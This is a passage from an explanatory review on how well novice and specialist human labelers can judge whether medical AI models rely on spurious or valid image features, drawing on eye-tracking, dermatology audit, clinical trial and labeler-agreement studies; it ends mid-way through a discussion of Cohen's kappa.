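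The reply does not overturn the result with human participants. The classifier was far better prepared than any of the 200 participants, because it had learned from 140 networks with known answers, half of which relied on the same cue it was tested on. An overseer who has one model and does not know the cue cannot train such a classifier. A classifier trained on many different planted cues might learn to recognise an unfamiliar one, but this experiment did not test that. The experiment also had no human viewers, so the claim that people cannot see the signal rests on the researchers' own inspection.

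The two papers also suggest that the explanation with the most information may not be the one people can use best. Cardozo and colleagues' classifier was only 57% to 74% accurate with concept-based explanations, usually the lowest accuracy of the three types. Yet concept scores were the only explanation that led Adebayo and colleagues' participants to reject a spurious model. The papers used different methods and tasks, but a few named concepts could plausibly leave out much of what a heatmap contains and still be easier for a person to read.

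People can sometimes learn how a model behaves without being given a list of cues it might be using. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues trained participants to predict the answers of a biased classifier of huskies and wolves. Three heatmap methods significantly improved their predictions. No heatmap method helped in another of the study's scenarios, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which recounts the experiments, adds that people did worse with uninformative heatmaps than with no heatmaps. Predicting a model's answers is also easier to learn from examples than deciding whether to reject the model.

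### Seeing a cue without objecting to it

A labeler may see the cue and still not count it against the model. Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025), in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, showed people images supposedly used to train a system that recognises emotions. In some versions the happy faces were white and the sad faces were Black. Most of the 769 participants across three experiments did not notice any bias. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, people mainly began to notice when they saw the system make more mistakes on one group. Black participants were more likely to see the problem, particularly when the unhappy faces were all Black. They presumably had no special expertise in reading facial expressions, but may have had more reason to be alert to this cue.

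A labeler looking at a set of top-activating examples likewise has to spot what the images have in common and realise that it matters. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, studied this by having 59 people who were not railway experts rate a simulated AI that judged whether a person near railway tracks was in danger. To explain each decision, the researchers showed five other images that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. If all five had the same background as the original, this suggested that the AI was relying on the background, which was irrelevant to the danger.

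Participants cared about the relevant features, giving an average rating of 60 out of 100 when the person's distance from the tracks stayed the same across the images and 49 when it varied. Of the 59 participants, 40 showed no real preference about the background, 14 gave higher ratings when it stayed the same, and only 5 correctly preferred it to vary. An instructional video had warned them that overly similar examples cast doubt on how well the AI will handle new images, but it did not mention backgrounds.

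Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have asked whether the background mattered to the danger, which is an easier question than whether the AI was using it. They may then have decided that the background didn't matter and ignored it. If so, they judged the cue's relevance correctly but still missed the fault. Participants also gave the AI more credit for a constant background when the distance varied, even though that was when the AI looked most like a model relying on a shortcut.

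People also make the opposite error. *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025) reports an earlier experiment with 33 participants that included sets of images of people doing various things in the same position relative to the tracks. Such a set would suggest that the AI had learned to ignore the particular action, which is desirable, but participants rated that AI no higher than one whose images all showed the same wrong action. A labeler who judged this way would mark down a feature for being suitably general.

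Clearer presentation helps somewhat. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), charts that showed the size and direction of each input's effect improved people's understanding of biased models by 0.68 standard deviations, but raised the bias they perceived by only 0.22. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) showed people words that a model used to detect fake reviews. When participants could not make sense of a word, they ignored it or made up a reason unrelated to the model. After reading a language model's description of the broader pattern behind the words, eight participants began to reason about the pattern instead. Those descriptions were conjectures, so a labeler who relies on them also needs a way to check them.

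### Does a list of features replace the warning?

Sparse autoencoders could help because they produce a list of features without anyone having to name a concept first. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that they are most useful when no concept has been named, including for finding spurious correlations in models that predict health outcomes. TCAV would test the hospital tag only if somebody thought of it, whereas an autoencoder might include the tag among its candidate features, and the labeler would only have to recognise it. This works only if the autoencoder has isolated the tag and the labeler reads that entry closely enough.

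Software can also shorten the list. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes an automatic search for features that an image model relies on heavily but that rarely appear together with the class in unbiased data. The search needs no human annotation, but it does need data without the misleading link. In a hospital's own archive, chest drains and pneumothorax appear together very often, so the search could easily miss the drain.

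No one appears to have repeated the blinded experiment with autoencoder features yet. The closest study is Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini's *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), in which five doctoral students had 30 minutes with a tool for inspecting the features of a news classifier. The students could rank the autoencoder's 6,144 features by how closely each was linked to the classifier's predictions or errors. One suggested question was whether any features were surprising or unintuitive, which is roughly the task of an unwarned labeler.

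The students found the rankings helpful, but some features made no sense to them, and others were hard to judge because the tool showed only a few words of each article. Kerrigan and colleagues wanted feedback on the tool and had not planted a cue, so their study did not measure how often students would find one. The students all did research related to interpretability and were working with everyday news, so an overseer inspecting a medical model without medical training would have a harder task. Nobody has yet measured how much a list of features would help such an overseer.

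## What specialists see in medical images that novices miss

An overseer without medical training who inspects a medical model's features has to interpret images that specialists spend years learning to read. Researchers have measured the gap between specialists and novices fairly well, mostly with eye trackers. These record fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot and takes in detail.

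### Where novices look

In *Where Do Neurologists Look When Viewing Brain CT Images?* (2011), Matsumoto, Terao and colleagues showed 12 neurologists and 12 controls six brain scans for 20 seconds each. The controls were nurses, medical technologists, psychologists and medical students, who knew something about the brain but had no formal training in reading scans. The team also ran a program that uses only visual properties, such as contrast, to predict which parts of an image will attract the eye.

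On one scan of a stroke, the program picked out a calcium deposit, a harmless effect of ageing that the controls kept looking at but the neurologists did not. The neurologists spent longer looking at a faint area of damage, which nine of them noticed, compared with only three of the controls. The groups hardly differed when the damage was conspicuous. On another scan, the neurologists first looked at a large haemorrhage after a median of 0.5 seconds, and the controls after 0.6 seconds.

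A labeler without medical training could describe a feature that responds to the deposit as a bright spot in the brain, but without knowing that the spot is harmless, they would have trouble judging whether the feature is legitimate. They would have trouble even identifying a feature that responds to the faint damage, because they might not see what its top-activating examples have in common.

Doctors at different stages of training show a similar pattern. In *Eye Movements as an Index of Pathologist Visual Expertise* (Brunyé, Carney and colleagues, 2014), seven physicians diagnosed ten digitised slides of breast tissue. Three were residents (doctors still training in their specialty), two were pathologists with other specialties, and two specialised in breast pathology. An expert had marked the region of each slide that mattered most for the diagnosis, and a program had marked the most eye-catching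 region, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis.

Residents and breast specialists both fixated on the diagnostic region 9.7 times per slide. But the residents fixated on the distracting region 2.8 times per slide, compared with 1.6 for the specialists, and returned to it nearly three times as often. When they looked at both regions, the residents usually looked at the distracting one first (14 out of 17 times), while the specialists usually started with the diagnostic one (7 out of 9). This was a pilot study with only seven participants, and the residents' diagnoses were about as accurate as the specialists'.

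Larger reviews support the general pattern. *Expertise Differences in the Comprehension of Visualizations* (Gegenfurtner, Lehtinen and Säljö, 2011) combined 296 results from eye-tracking studies across many professions. Expertise had a correlation of 0.53 with the number of fixations on relevant areas and −0.31 with the number on irrelevant areas. However, the second figure comes from only 65 people, and more than half of the studies were about sport. *A systematic review of eye-tracking technology in electrocardiogram interpretation research* (2025) also describes novices as often looking at prominent parts of the heart trace that matter little for the diagnosis. Novices made about 2,800 fixations over ten traces, and experts about 1,400.

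Experts also look at abnormalities sooner than novices do. *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance* (van der Gijp, Ravesloot and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 22 radiology studies with 526 observers in total. Experts tended to fixate on an abnormality within 0.5 to 2 seconds in mammograms and CT scans, and after about 3 seconds in X-rays of the chest or skeleton. Novices typically took 1.5 to 2 times as long, and up to 4.5 times as long when the abnormality was subtle or the second one in the image.

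### Looking at the right place without recognising it

Speed matters less to a labeler, who has no time limit and often has a heatmap marking the region. A good heatmap would be enough if novices only had trouble finding the right place.

In the brain-scan study, the controls looked at the large haemorrhage about as long as the neurologists did. All 12 neurologists diagnosed it correctly, but none of the controls correctly diagnosed any of the five abnormal scans. The comparison is a little unfair because a diagnosis requires medical vocabulary as well as perception, but a labeler also needs some of that vocabulary to say what a feature detects.

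The review *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* describes a study in which medical students, like qualified radiologists, changed how they scanned chest X-rays depending on whether the disease was spread out or confined to one spot. The students were still significantly worse at identifying the likely diagnosis. According to the review, this suggests that people learn to detect abnormalities before they learn to interpret them.

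Where people look is also a poor guide to whether they are right. *Eye tracking reveals expertise-related differences in the time-course of medical image inspection* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2020) followed up the pilot with 92 residents and experienced pathologists. Both groups were about equally likely to find the critical regions early, although the experienced pathologists looked at them more often and for longer. None of the seven viewing behaviours measured was significantly associated with a correct diagnosis. An overseer therefore couldn't vet a labeler by checking that they looked at the right part of each image.

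Working with medical images every day doesn't close the gap either. *The Effect of Expertise on Eye Movement Behaviour in Medical Image Perception* (Bertram, Helle and colleagues, 2013) compared radiologists with psychology students and with radiographers, who operate the scanners. The radiologists were better than both groups at detecting enlarged lymph nodes, which stand out less than the other abnormalities in the study. Job titles are only a rough guide to skill, though. In a study of 26 people looking for nodules in chest X-rays, reported in AuntMinnie's *Image perception*, some did better than their rank and years of experience would suggest.

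### What a model learns from novices' labels

Novices can also affect an audit before anyone inspects a feature, by supplying the labels that define a concept. In *Deep learning from multiple experts improves identification of amyloid neuropathologies*, Wong, Tang and colleagues (2022) studied what a network learns from such labels. Amyloid is a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Five neuropathology experts and two undergraduates with no formal training in the subject each labeled the same 20,099 small images of stained brain tissue, marking whether each image contained a plaque with a dense core, a diffuse plaque, or amyloid in a blood vessel.

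The team trained separate networks on each person's labels and on combinations of the experts' labels. They then used heatmaps to compare a network trained on one undergraduate's labels with one trained on a consensus, in which an image counted as positive if at least two experts had marked it. The novice network's heatmaps were more spread out and gave more weight to details irrelevant to the task. They mostly contained the regions in the consensus network's heatmaps, plus extra area around them. The pattern was the same for both undergraduates.

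This is suggestive, but the comparison is between one novice and a combination of experts, so both expertise and the number of labelers differ. The consensus network's heatmaps also looked more focused than those of networks trained on a single expert, so combining labelers may explain part of the effect. Wong and colleagues say the finding needs testing with more novices.

If it holds up, it would matter for methods such as TCAV, which depend on a user's example images. A novice who collected examples of cored plaques might define a broader concept, such as any dark patch of stain. The novice could then conclude that a model relies on cored plaques when it relies on the stain. The risk is probably smaller for conspicuous objects, since non-experts in a study by Cheplygina and colleagues labeled chest drains well enough to train a detector.

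Checking a labeler's consistency would not reveal the problem, because a person can apply the wrong concept consistently. Six months later, all seven people labeled some of the same images again. The undergraduates repeated their earlier answers 90% to 97% of the time, depending on the type of amyloid, and the experts 92% to 98%.

### An audit that relied on dermatologists

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, audited five classifiers built to distinguish melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes, with specialists judging what the models relied on. Two classifiers came from phone apps, two (DeepDerm and ModelDerm) came from academic research, and the fifth was modeled on the winner of a public competition. None performed satisfactorily on 282 images known to be absent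 from all their training data.

Heatmaps would have been of limited use here, because many properties of a skin lesion overlap or extend across the whole image. The team instead trained generative models to alter each image until the classifier changed its answer. Let f(x) be the classifier's malignancy score for image x, and let G(x, t) be an altered version of x that should receive the score t. Training pushed each generative model to meet three conditions:

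- G(x, t) looks like a real photograph of skin.
- f(G(x, t)) ≈ t, so the classifier gives the altered image the intended score.
- G(G(x, t), f(x)) ≈ x, so changing the score back recovers the original image.

For each original image, the generative model produced one version that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. The classifier probably used whatever differed between the two. In an earlier form of the technique, the model could also alter details that had no effect on the classifier, so the team changed the training to discourage this.

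Two board-certified dermatologists, each with six years of experience, then compared the pairs without knowing which version the classifier had called malignant. They worked independently on pairs made from 192 originals for each of the five classifiers. For each pair, they said which image looked more like melanoma and how the two differed. They described the differences in their own words for the first 100 pairs, and after that they could choose from a list compiled from those descriptions or add a new one. A set of 20 pairs took about half an hour, so all 960 pairs would take each dermatologist about 24 hours.

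To judge whether each attribute was medically sound, the team compared the results with the dermatology literature and the opinions of two board-certified dermatologists. These were some of the main findings:

| Attribute | Effect on the classifiers | Medical standing |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards malignant, except for ModelDerm on magnified images | Sound |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards malignant | Sound |
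| Atypical pigment network | Influenced three classifiers on magnified images | Sound |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Influenced some classifiers, mainly the competition-style one | Sound |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Direction varied by classifier | Debatable: they may reflect age or sun exposure but appear in no diagnostic guideline |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually towards benign on magnified images, sometimes towards malignant on ordinary photographs | Probably irrelevant, though it may hint at where on the body the lesion is |
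| Pinker image | Direction varied by classifier | Almost certainly spurious: a matter of lighting or colour balance |
| Darker surrounding skin | Towards malignant | Worrying: it may reflect skin tone, lighting or camera settings |

The team tested one of these attributes, pinkness, directly by shifting the colour of all 20,260 magnified images. DeepDerm gave pinker images lower malignancy scores and Scanoma, one of the phone apps, gave them higher ones, as the dermatologists' descriptions had implied. This is good evidence for the pinkness finding, but the team had no reliable way to change most of the other attributes one at a time.

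The audit included no laypeople, so it did not measure how much the dermatologists' training contributed. The table suggests that training mattered more for some attributes than for others. Most people could see that one image was pinker or hairier than another, but few could name an atypical pigment network or a blue-white veil. The questionable attributes were mostly easy to describe, while several of the sound ones required specialist vocabulary. A layperson might therefore have identified many of the spurious cues but had trouble recognising the legitimate evidence.

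A layperson might guess that the tint of a photograph should not affect a diagnosis, but would have little basis for judging whether brown spots should. Even specialists have not settled that question, because sun exposure, which can cause brown spots, is a risk factor for melanoma. Hair is also harder to judge than it seems. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, a dermatologist who worked on the audit, suggests that a classifier could link hair to melanoma because of a coincidence in its training images. Someone would have to examine the training data to confirm this.

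The dermatologists could also report only what they noticed and could put into words. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that the dermatologists may have missed patterns peculiar to AI, and that a change too subtle to see could have a large effect on a classifier. A classifier that agreed with the dermatologists was also not necessarily accurate. Scanoma agreed with them most often about which image looked more malignant, but other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma.

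### Training and checklists

Experience clearly improves how well people read medical images, but the improvement takes years of residency, which is too long for an overseer who needs a labeler this month. In *The Effect of Experience on Visual Search Patterns in Retinal Imaging Analysis* (2025), the most junior residents diagnosed 53% of retinal images correctly on average, compared with 96% for fully qualified specialists.

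Attempts to speed this up by teaching novices to search as experts do have been disappointing. Van der Gijp and colleagues found only one randomised trial, in which 75 novices read chest X-rays, and the training had no significant effect on how well they detected abnormalities. *EYE-ECG* (2024), which reports a later trial with students learning to read heart traces, also describes limited progress in using experts' search strategies to measurably improve skill.

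One likely reason is that experts' eye movements result partly from what they know. According to *The Holistic Processing Account of Visual Expertise in Medical Image Perception*, experts may search efficiently because they take in more through their peripheral vision, or because they know where abnormalities tend to occur. Copying their eye movements does not give a novice that perceptual ability or that knowledge.

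Practice at spotting the abnormality itself looks more promising. Papesh, Hout and colleagues (2025), in *Eye-Tracking as a Lens into Expertise Development in Visual Search*, trained people to find subtle anomalies in a laboratory version of such tasks. Participants improved with experience, and sooner when the training was perceptual. They became faster at both scanning the images and recognising the anomalies. An hour with sorted examples of lung edges and skin folds might similarly help a labeler identify them, although medical images may take much longer to learn than laboratory ones.

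A written checklist is better suited to judging whether a feature is legitimate. The ABCDE rule for melanoma, which is meant for patients as well as doctors, lists asymmetry, an irregular border, uneven colour, a diameter above 6 mm and evolution over time. A layperson using it could approve a feature that responds to the number of colours in a lesion and question one that responds to hair. They might also question a feature for atypical pigment networks, which dermatologists use but the list does not mention. A short checklist could therefore help a labeler catch more illegitimate features but also lead them to question more legitimate ones.

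In *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques in deep neural networks* (Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues, 2023), two dermatologists scored 100 melanoma images for asymmetry, border and colour, then scored a model's explanatory heatmaps for the same properties. The two sets of scores agreed fully or partly 85% to 94% of the time, depending on the heatmap method.

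These figures are weak evidence that a checklist can expose a bad model. All 100 images were melanomas that the model had classified correctly. The system had also cut each lesion out of its surroundings, which removed most background cues. The scorers were specialists, so the study did not test whether a novice could use the list.

### Reading a scan and judging a feature

In nearly all these studies, people were searching images for disease. A labeler's task differs in ways that could help a novice. A labeler sees many images that activate the same feature, often with the relevant region marked. DeGrave and colleagues' method also shows two versions of the same lesion, so the viewer only has to say what changed. A layperson who would never find a faint abnormality on a single scan might be able to describe it after seeing it marked in 20. The figures for search time and missed lesions therefore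 probably overstate how badly novices would do at identifying a feature.

Specialists may also have less of an advantage in noticing spurious cues, because they learn to skip the parts of an image that have no bearing on the diagnosis, and a cue may be in those parts. A radiologist looking for a fracture has no reason to study the hospital's tag in the corner. A novice drawn to conspicuous detail might notice the tag sooner, but could also be drawn to many harmless details. No one appears to have tested this directly.

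A small study suggests that clinical experience may not help people notice oddities unrelated to disease. In *When expertise fails* (2026), 31 dermatologists looked at three real photographs of vitiligo, a condition that causes pale patches of skin, and one generated by AI. Residents picked out the generated image more often than senior dermatologists did. Once they knew the answer, the senior dermatologists could point to specific biological inconsistencies in the image, while the residents had relied mainly on intuition. The study used only one generated image, so the result may not generalise.

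## When specialists also accept the wrong cue

Specialists can also misjudge a model. They sometimes see a spurious cue and follow the model anyway. They cannot see other cues at all, and a model may also rely on valid evidence that their field has not yet recognised.

### Seeing the cue and following the model

In a randomised trial published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a biased model. The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in 13 US states. They read real cases of acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways.

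The clinicians' accuracy was 73% on two cases without AI. They then saw six cases with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the team had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which for this model highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

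These are the changes in accuracy from the 73% baseline, in percentage points:

| | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered 2.3 points (before rounding) of the loss from the biased model, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have helped somewhat or done slight harm, but they very probably didn't reverse the whole loss.

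Healthcare IT News' *JAMA research* quotes the researchers' conclusion that explanations "did not help clinicians recognize systematically biased AI models". But the study's main outcome was diagnostic accuracy, which doesn't distinguish a clinician who noticed the highlighted bones and followed the model anyway from one who never noticed them.

Lack of medical knowledge is an unlikely explanation, since all of these clinicians would have known that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs. Unfamiliarity with AI is more plausible. According to Healthcare Dive, nearly 67% of participants did not know that models could be systematically biased, and the researchers suggest that clinicians may need more training with explanations. A clinician might also have dismissed the highlighted bones as noise, which would be a reasonable guess about many heatmaps, since Adebayo and colleagues found heatmaps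 that highlighted a tag even when the model did not rely on it.

Some clinicians may have understood the heatmap and still approved of the model. Pneumonia is more common in old age, so age can seem like a sensible cue for a model to use.

Trust in the model's answer probably matters too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Correct suggestions may have raised the higher figures, so the drops probably overstate how much of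 their own judgement readers gave up, but experience still protected them only partly.

### Trials with wrong predictions and faulty explanations

More recent trials have looked at how clinicians respond when the AI's answer, its explanation or both are wrong. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) asked 31 medical geneticists to label each of 18 photographs of faces with one of five genetic syndromes or "unaffected". They answered once on their own and again after seeing a model's prediction, which was wrong for a third of the photographs. Thirteen also saw heatmaps and scores for the relevance of the eyes, nose and mouth.

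When the model was wrong, accuracy fell by about 21 percentage points in both groups. Confidence, on a five-point scale, fell by 0.15 points among those who saw the explanations and by 0.06 among those who did not. The explanations may have raised doubts that were too weak to change a diagnosis. With so few participants and such small shifts, the difference could also be due to chance.

Clinicians may also overlook a bad explanation if the answer that comes with it is right. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases, most of them with help from the language model GPT-4 (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*). One group saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning. They adopted its diagnosis 90.8% of the time when the diagnosis and reasoning were both correct, 94.0% when only the diagnosis was correct, and 30.4%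 when the diagnosis was wrong.

So they were fairly good at judging the diagnosis, but errors in the reasoning made little difference to whether they accepted it. Each of these percentages is based on only a few cases, so the exact values are uncertain. The pattern would be a problem for a feature audit, which is supposed to catch models that get the right answer for the wrong reason.

The format of the explanation mattered more. A second group saw a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and adopted GPT-4's wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of options may discourage doctors from considering anything else. A labeler who receives a list of candidate descriptions for a feature could also fail to consider descriptions that aren't on it.

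He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tested faulty explanations on clinicians. Their system recommends insulin doses and lists the factors behind each recommendation, such as a recent blood glucose reading. For ten cases, they kept the recommended dose but shuffled the factors and their effects, and experts checked that none of the resulting explanations was medically plausible. Eight clinicians then chose doses without knowing that the explanations were faulty.

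The system's benefit shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior doctors. This is weaker evidence of gullibility than it seems, because the measure of benefit combined dose accuracy with the clinician's confidence. A doctor who sensibly became less confident after noticing that the explanation made no sense could have scored worse.

Small samples are common in this research. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical imaging models, and treated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias. Heatmaps and similar methods often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Explanations based on examples or concepts were more promising, and improved both opinions and decisions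 in several studies. This is mildly encouraging for feature audits, which usually rely on examples.

The task in all of these trials also differs from an audit. The clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient and could ignore the explanation, whereas a labeler has to judge the feature itself. Many of Jabbour and colleagues' participants might have objected to the bones if someone had asked about them directly. The trials are therefore better evidence about doctors who supervise a model during ordinary work than about specialists who audit one.

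### Cues that specialists cannot see

Asking a specialist directly won't help if they cannot see the cue. Radiologists widely believe that it is almost impossible to tell a patient's race from a medical image. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from such images. On X-rays from sources outside the training data, the networks' AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99.

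The team then tried to work out what the networks were using. They tested several possible explanations by checking how well each kind of information predicted race:

| Information available | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Chest X-ray without bone density information | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Diagnoses alone | at most 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |

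None of the alternatives worked nearly as well as the X-ray itself. The information was not confined to one part of the image either. In most cases a ninth of the image was enough to match the performance of the whole, and heatmaps did not consistently highlight any region. When the team kept only the fine detail, the networks still performed well on pictures that its radiologists could not recognise as X-rays.

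A radiologist who inspected the top-activating examples of a feature like this would see ordinary chest X-rays and have no visual reason to suspect race. They might call the feature uninterpretable or settle on some anatomical detail that the images happened to share.

Gichoya and colleagues did not test radiologists on the task, so this part of their argument rests on the profession's general belief. The evidence is better for photographs of the retina. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) cites experiments in which ophthalmologists could not tell a patient's sex from these photographs above chance. The model in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021) predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.93. On photographs from another clinic, its accuracy was 85% for healthy eyes but 69%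 for eyes with disease in the fovea, the spot that provides sharp central vision. This suggests the fovea carries some of the information, but an ophthalmologist still would not know what to look for there.

These results show that a network can learn to identify race or sex when researchers train it to, but not that a network trained to detect disease relies on either. An overseer could check for such reliance using patients' records, for example by comparing how active a feature is in patients of different recorded races. The comparison requires the records but no skill in reading X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues recommend that medical imaging datasets include self-reported race where possible.

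Other invisible cues come from how a hospital takes its images, and an overseer may not think to look for them in the records. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained simple networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The AUROC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans (Medical Independent, 2025). Knees do not show what people eat or drink, so the networks must have used something else that varied with diet, such as differences in X-ray equipment. Hill told Healthcare in Europe that the researchers found a network could even learn the year an X-ray was taken.

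A doctor's knowledge helps here only because the task is absurd. Any doctor would reject, without inspecting its features, a model that supposedly predicts from a knee X-ray whether someone eats beans. If the same network had learned to grade arthritis partly from the same differences in equipment, its answers would have seemed reasonable.

### Valid evidence that specialists do not recognise

A specialist may also fail to recognise a feature that is good evidence. In prostate cancer, the connective tissue around a tumour can change in ways that pathologists call reactive stroma. Standard grading is based on the glands and does not take reactive stroma into account. In *Computational Mapping of Reactive Stroma in Prostate Cancer Yields Interpretable, Prognostic Biomarkers*, Pleasure, Redekop and colleagues (2026) trained a network called PROTAS to detect it in ordinary stained slides.

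No public dataset marks reactive stroma, so the team labelled tissue by location. They counted stroma inside a significant tumour as reactive, and stroma at least 10 mm from any tumour in patients with low-grade cancer as normal. They removed patches that contained gland or tumour cells so that the network could not simply detect the cancer. The network's AUROC on new patients was 0.85.

Four board-certified pathologists, three of them specialists in this area, then classified 100 patches as normal or abnormal. Half the patches were reactive by the team's definition, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The best pathologist reached 59%, a majority vote of all four reached 55%, and the network reached 70%. The pathologists barely agreed with each other, with Cohen's kappa between pairs ranging from 0.013 to 0.279.

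When the best pathologist called a patch abnormal, it was reactive 60% of the time. Patches that this pathologist called normal were still reactive about 43% of the time, as calculated from the published figures. An overseer who relied on these pathologists to judge a reactive-stroma feature would get answers not much better than chance.

The comparison favours the network, which had learned the team's definition from thousands of examples, while the pathologists had only the words "normal" and "abnormal". The definition is also questionable, because it depends on where the tissue was and not on whether anyone had confirmed a change in it. Since the normal patches came only from patients with low-grade cancer, the network might also have learned some other difference between the patients.

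Patient outcomes provide better evidence that the feature is valid. Pleasure and colleagues used the pattern of reactive stroma to predict whether cancer would return after surgery in 164 men. They measured success with the c-index, the chance that a model ranks two patients in the right order of risk (0.5 is guessing). It was 0.71 for the stroma alone, 0.74 for measurements of the tumour, 0.80 for the two together, and 0.66 for an established clinical score. The predicted reactive areas also had larger cell nuclei, more disorganised collagen and different gene activity. But the patients came from one hospital, and the original network performed no better than chance on needle biopsies until the team retrained it.

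Specialists can sometimes learn to see such a feature once someone points it out. *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2021) describes a network that predicted survival from slides of bowel tumours without instructions about which features to use. To interpret it, the researchers grouped image patches that the network represented in similar ways. According to the review *SARIFA and Lipid Metabolic Reprogramming in Prostate Cancer* (2026), the group most strongly linked to high predicted risk showed small clusters of tumour cells next to fat. The researchers called this the tumour-adipose feature.

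They then asked five people to say which of 200 patches contained the feature. The two pathologists were right 87.0% and 90.5% of the time, and the three non-pathologists were right 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5% of the time. Identifying the feature evidently did not take a pathologist's training once someone had isolated and described it.

A pathologist using the standard grading criteria might still have rejected the feature. In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning-Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023) therefore tested it on a separate set of patients. Pathologists learned to score it consistently, and their scores separated patients by risk. Nobody fully understands the biology yet, but a model built only to predict survival can reasonably rely on a feature that keeps predicting survival in new patients.

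Some pathologists had independently noticed the same thing. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (2024) found that the feature closely resembles one that people had described as tumour cells in direct contact with fat. A few specialists may therefore know about a feature that is new to most of their field, and an overseer who consults only one or two may not ask the ones who do. The meta-analysis *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (2026) found that the evidence for the feature people described is still all retrospective.

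### Acting on a specialist's verdict

When a cue is visible and the field understands it, a specialist's objection to the feature is strong evidence against it, but the lack of an objection is only weak evidence for it. An overseer can learn more from the specialist by asking about each feature directly and hiding the model's prediction until they have answered, much as DeGrave and colleagues did with their dermatologists.

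When specialists can't see a cue, their approval is almost no evidence that the model uses the intended feature, because they can judge only what they see. Their knowledge becomes useful again once other evidence has identified the feature. For example, a radiologist who learns that a feature tracks the X-ray machine can immediately say that it has nothing to do with arthritis.

If a specialist rejects a feature because it is unfamiliar, the overseer has a reason to test it before removing it. Without the stromal measurements, the c-index of Pleasure and colleagues' best model would have fallen from 0.80 to 0.74. Those figures are very uncertain, but that is a substantial loss to risk on the judgment of pathologists who barely agreed with one another.

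A specialist shown the top-activating examples of a race feature and of a reactive-stroma feature might well say that the images in each set have nothing medically meaningful in common. One of these features may be a spurious cue and the other good evidence, but the overseer would need patient records, outcomes or an experiment on the model to find out which is which.

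## What agreement between labelers does and does not show

An overseer who cannot check a verdict against records or outcomes will often ask a second labeler. Interpretability papers often report agreement between labelers as evidence that the labels are good. High agreement suggests that the labelers understood the question the same way and weren't guessing. It is weaker evidence that they were right, because people can also agree by chance or by making the same mistake.

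### Correcting for chance

Percent agreement is the share of features on which two labelers give the same verdict. It can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. Two labelers who each flag a random 5% of features as spurious will agree on about 90% of all features, nearly always because neither flagged the feature.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement. The chance agreement, pₑ, is how often the labelers would agree if each flagged the same share of features but picked them at random. If one flags a share a and the other a share b, then pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, so the two random labelers score about 0.

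Kappa has a drawback of its own: it falls when one verdict is rare, even if the labelers are just as accurate as before. Take two labelers who each have a sensitivity and specificity of 90% and who make their errors independently. They agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, however many features are spurious. But the chance agreement changes:

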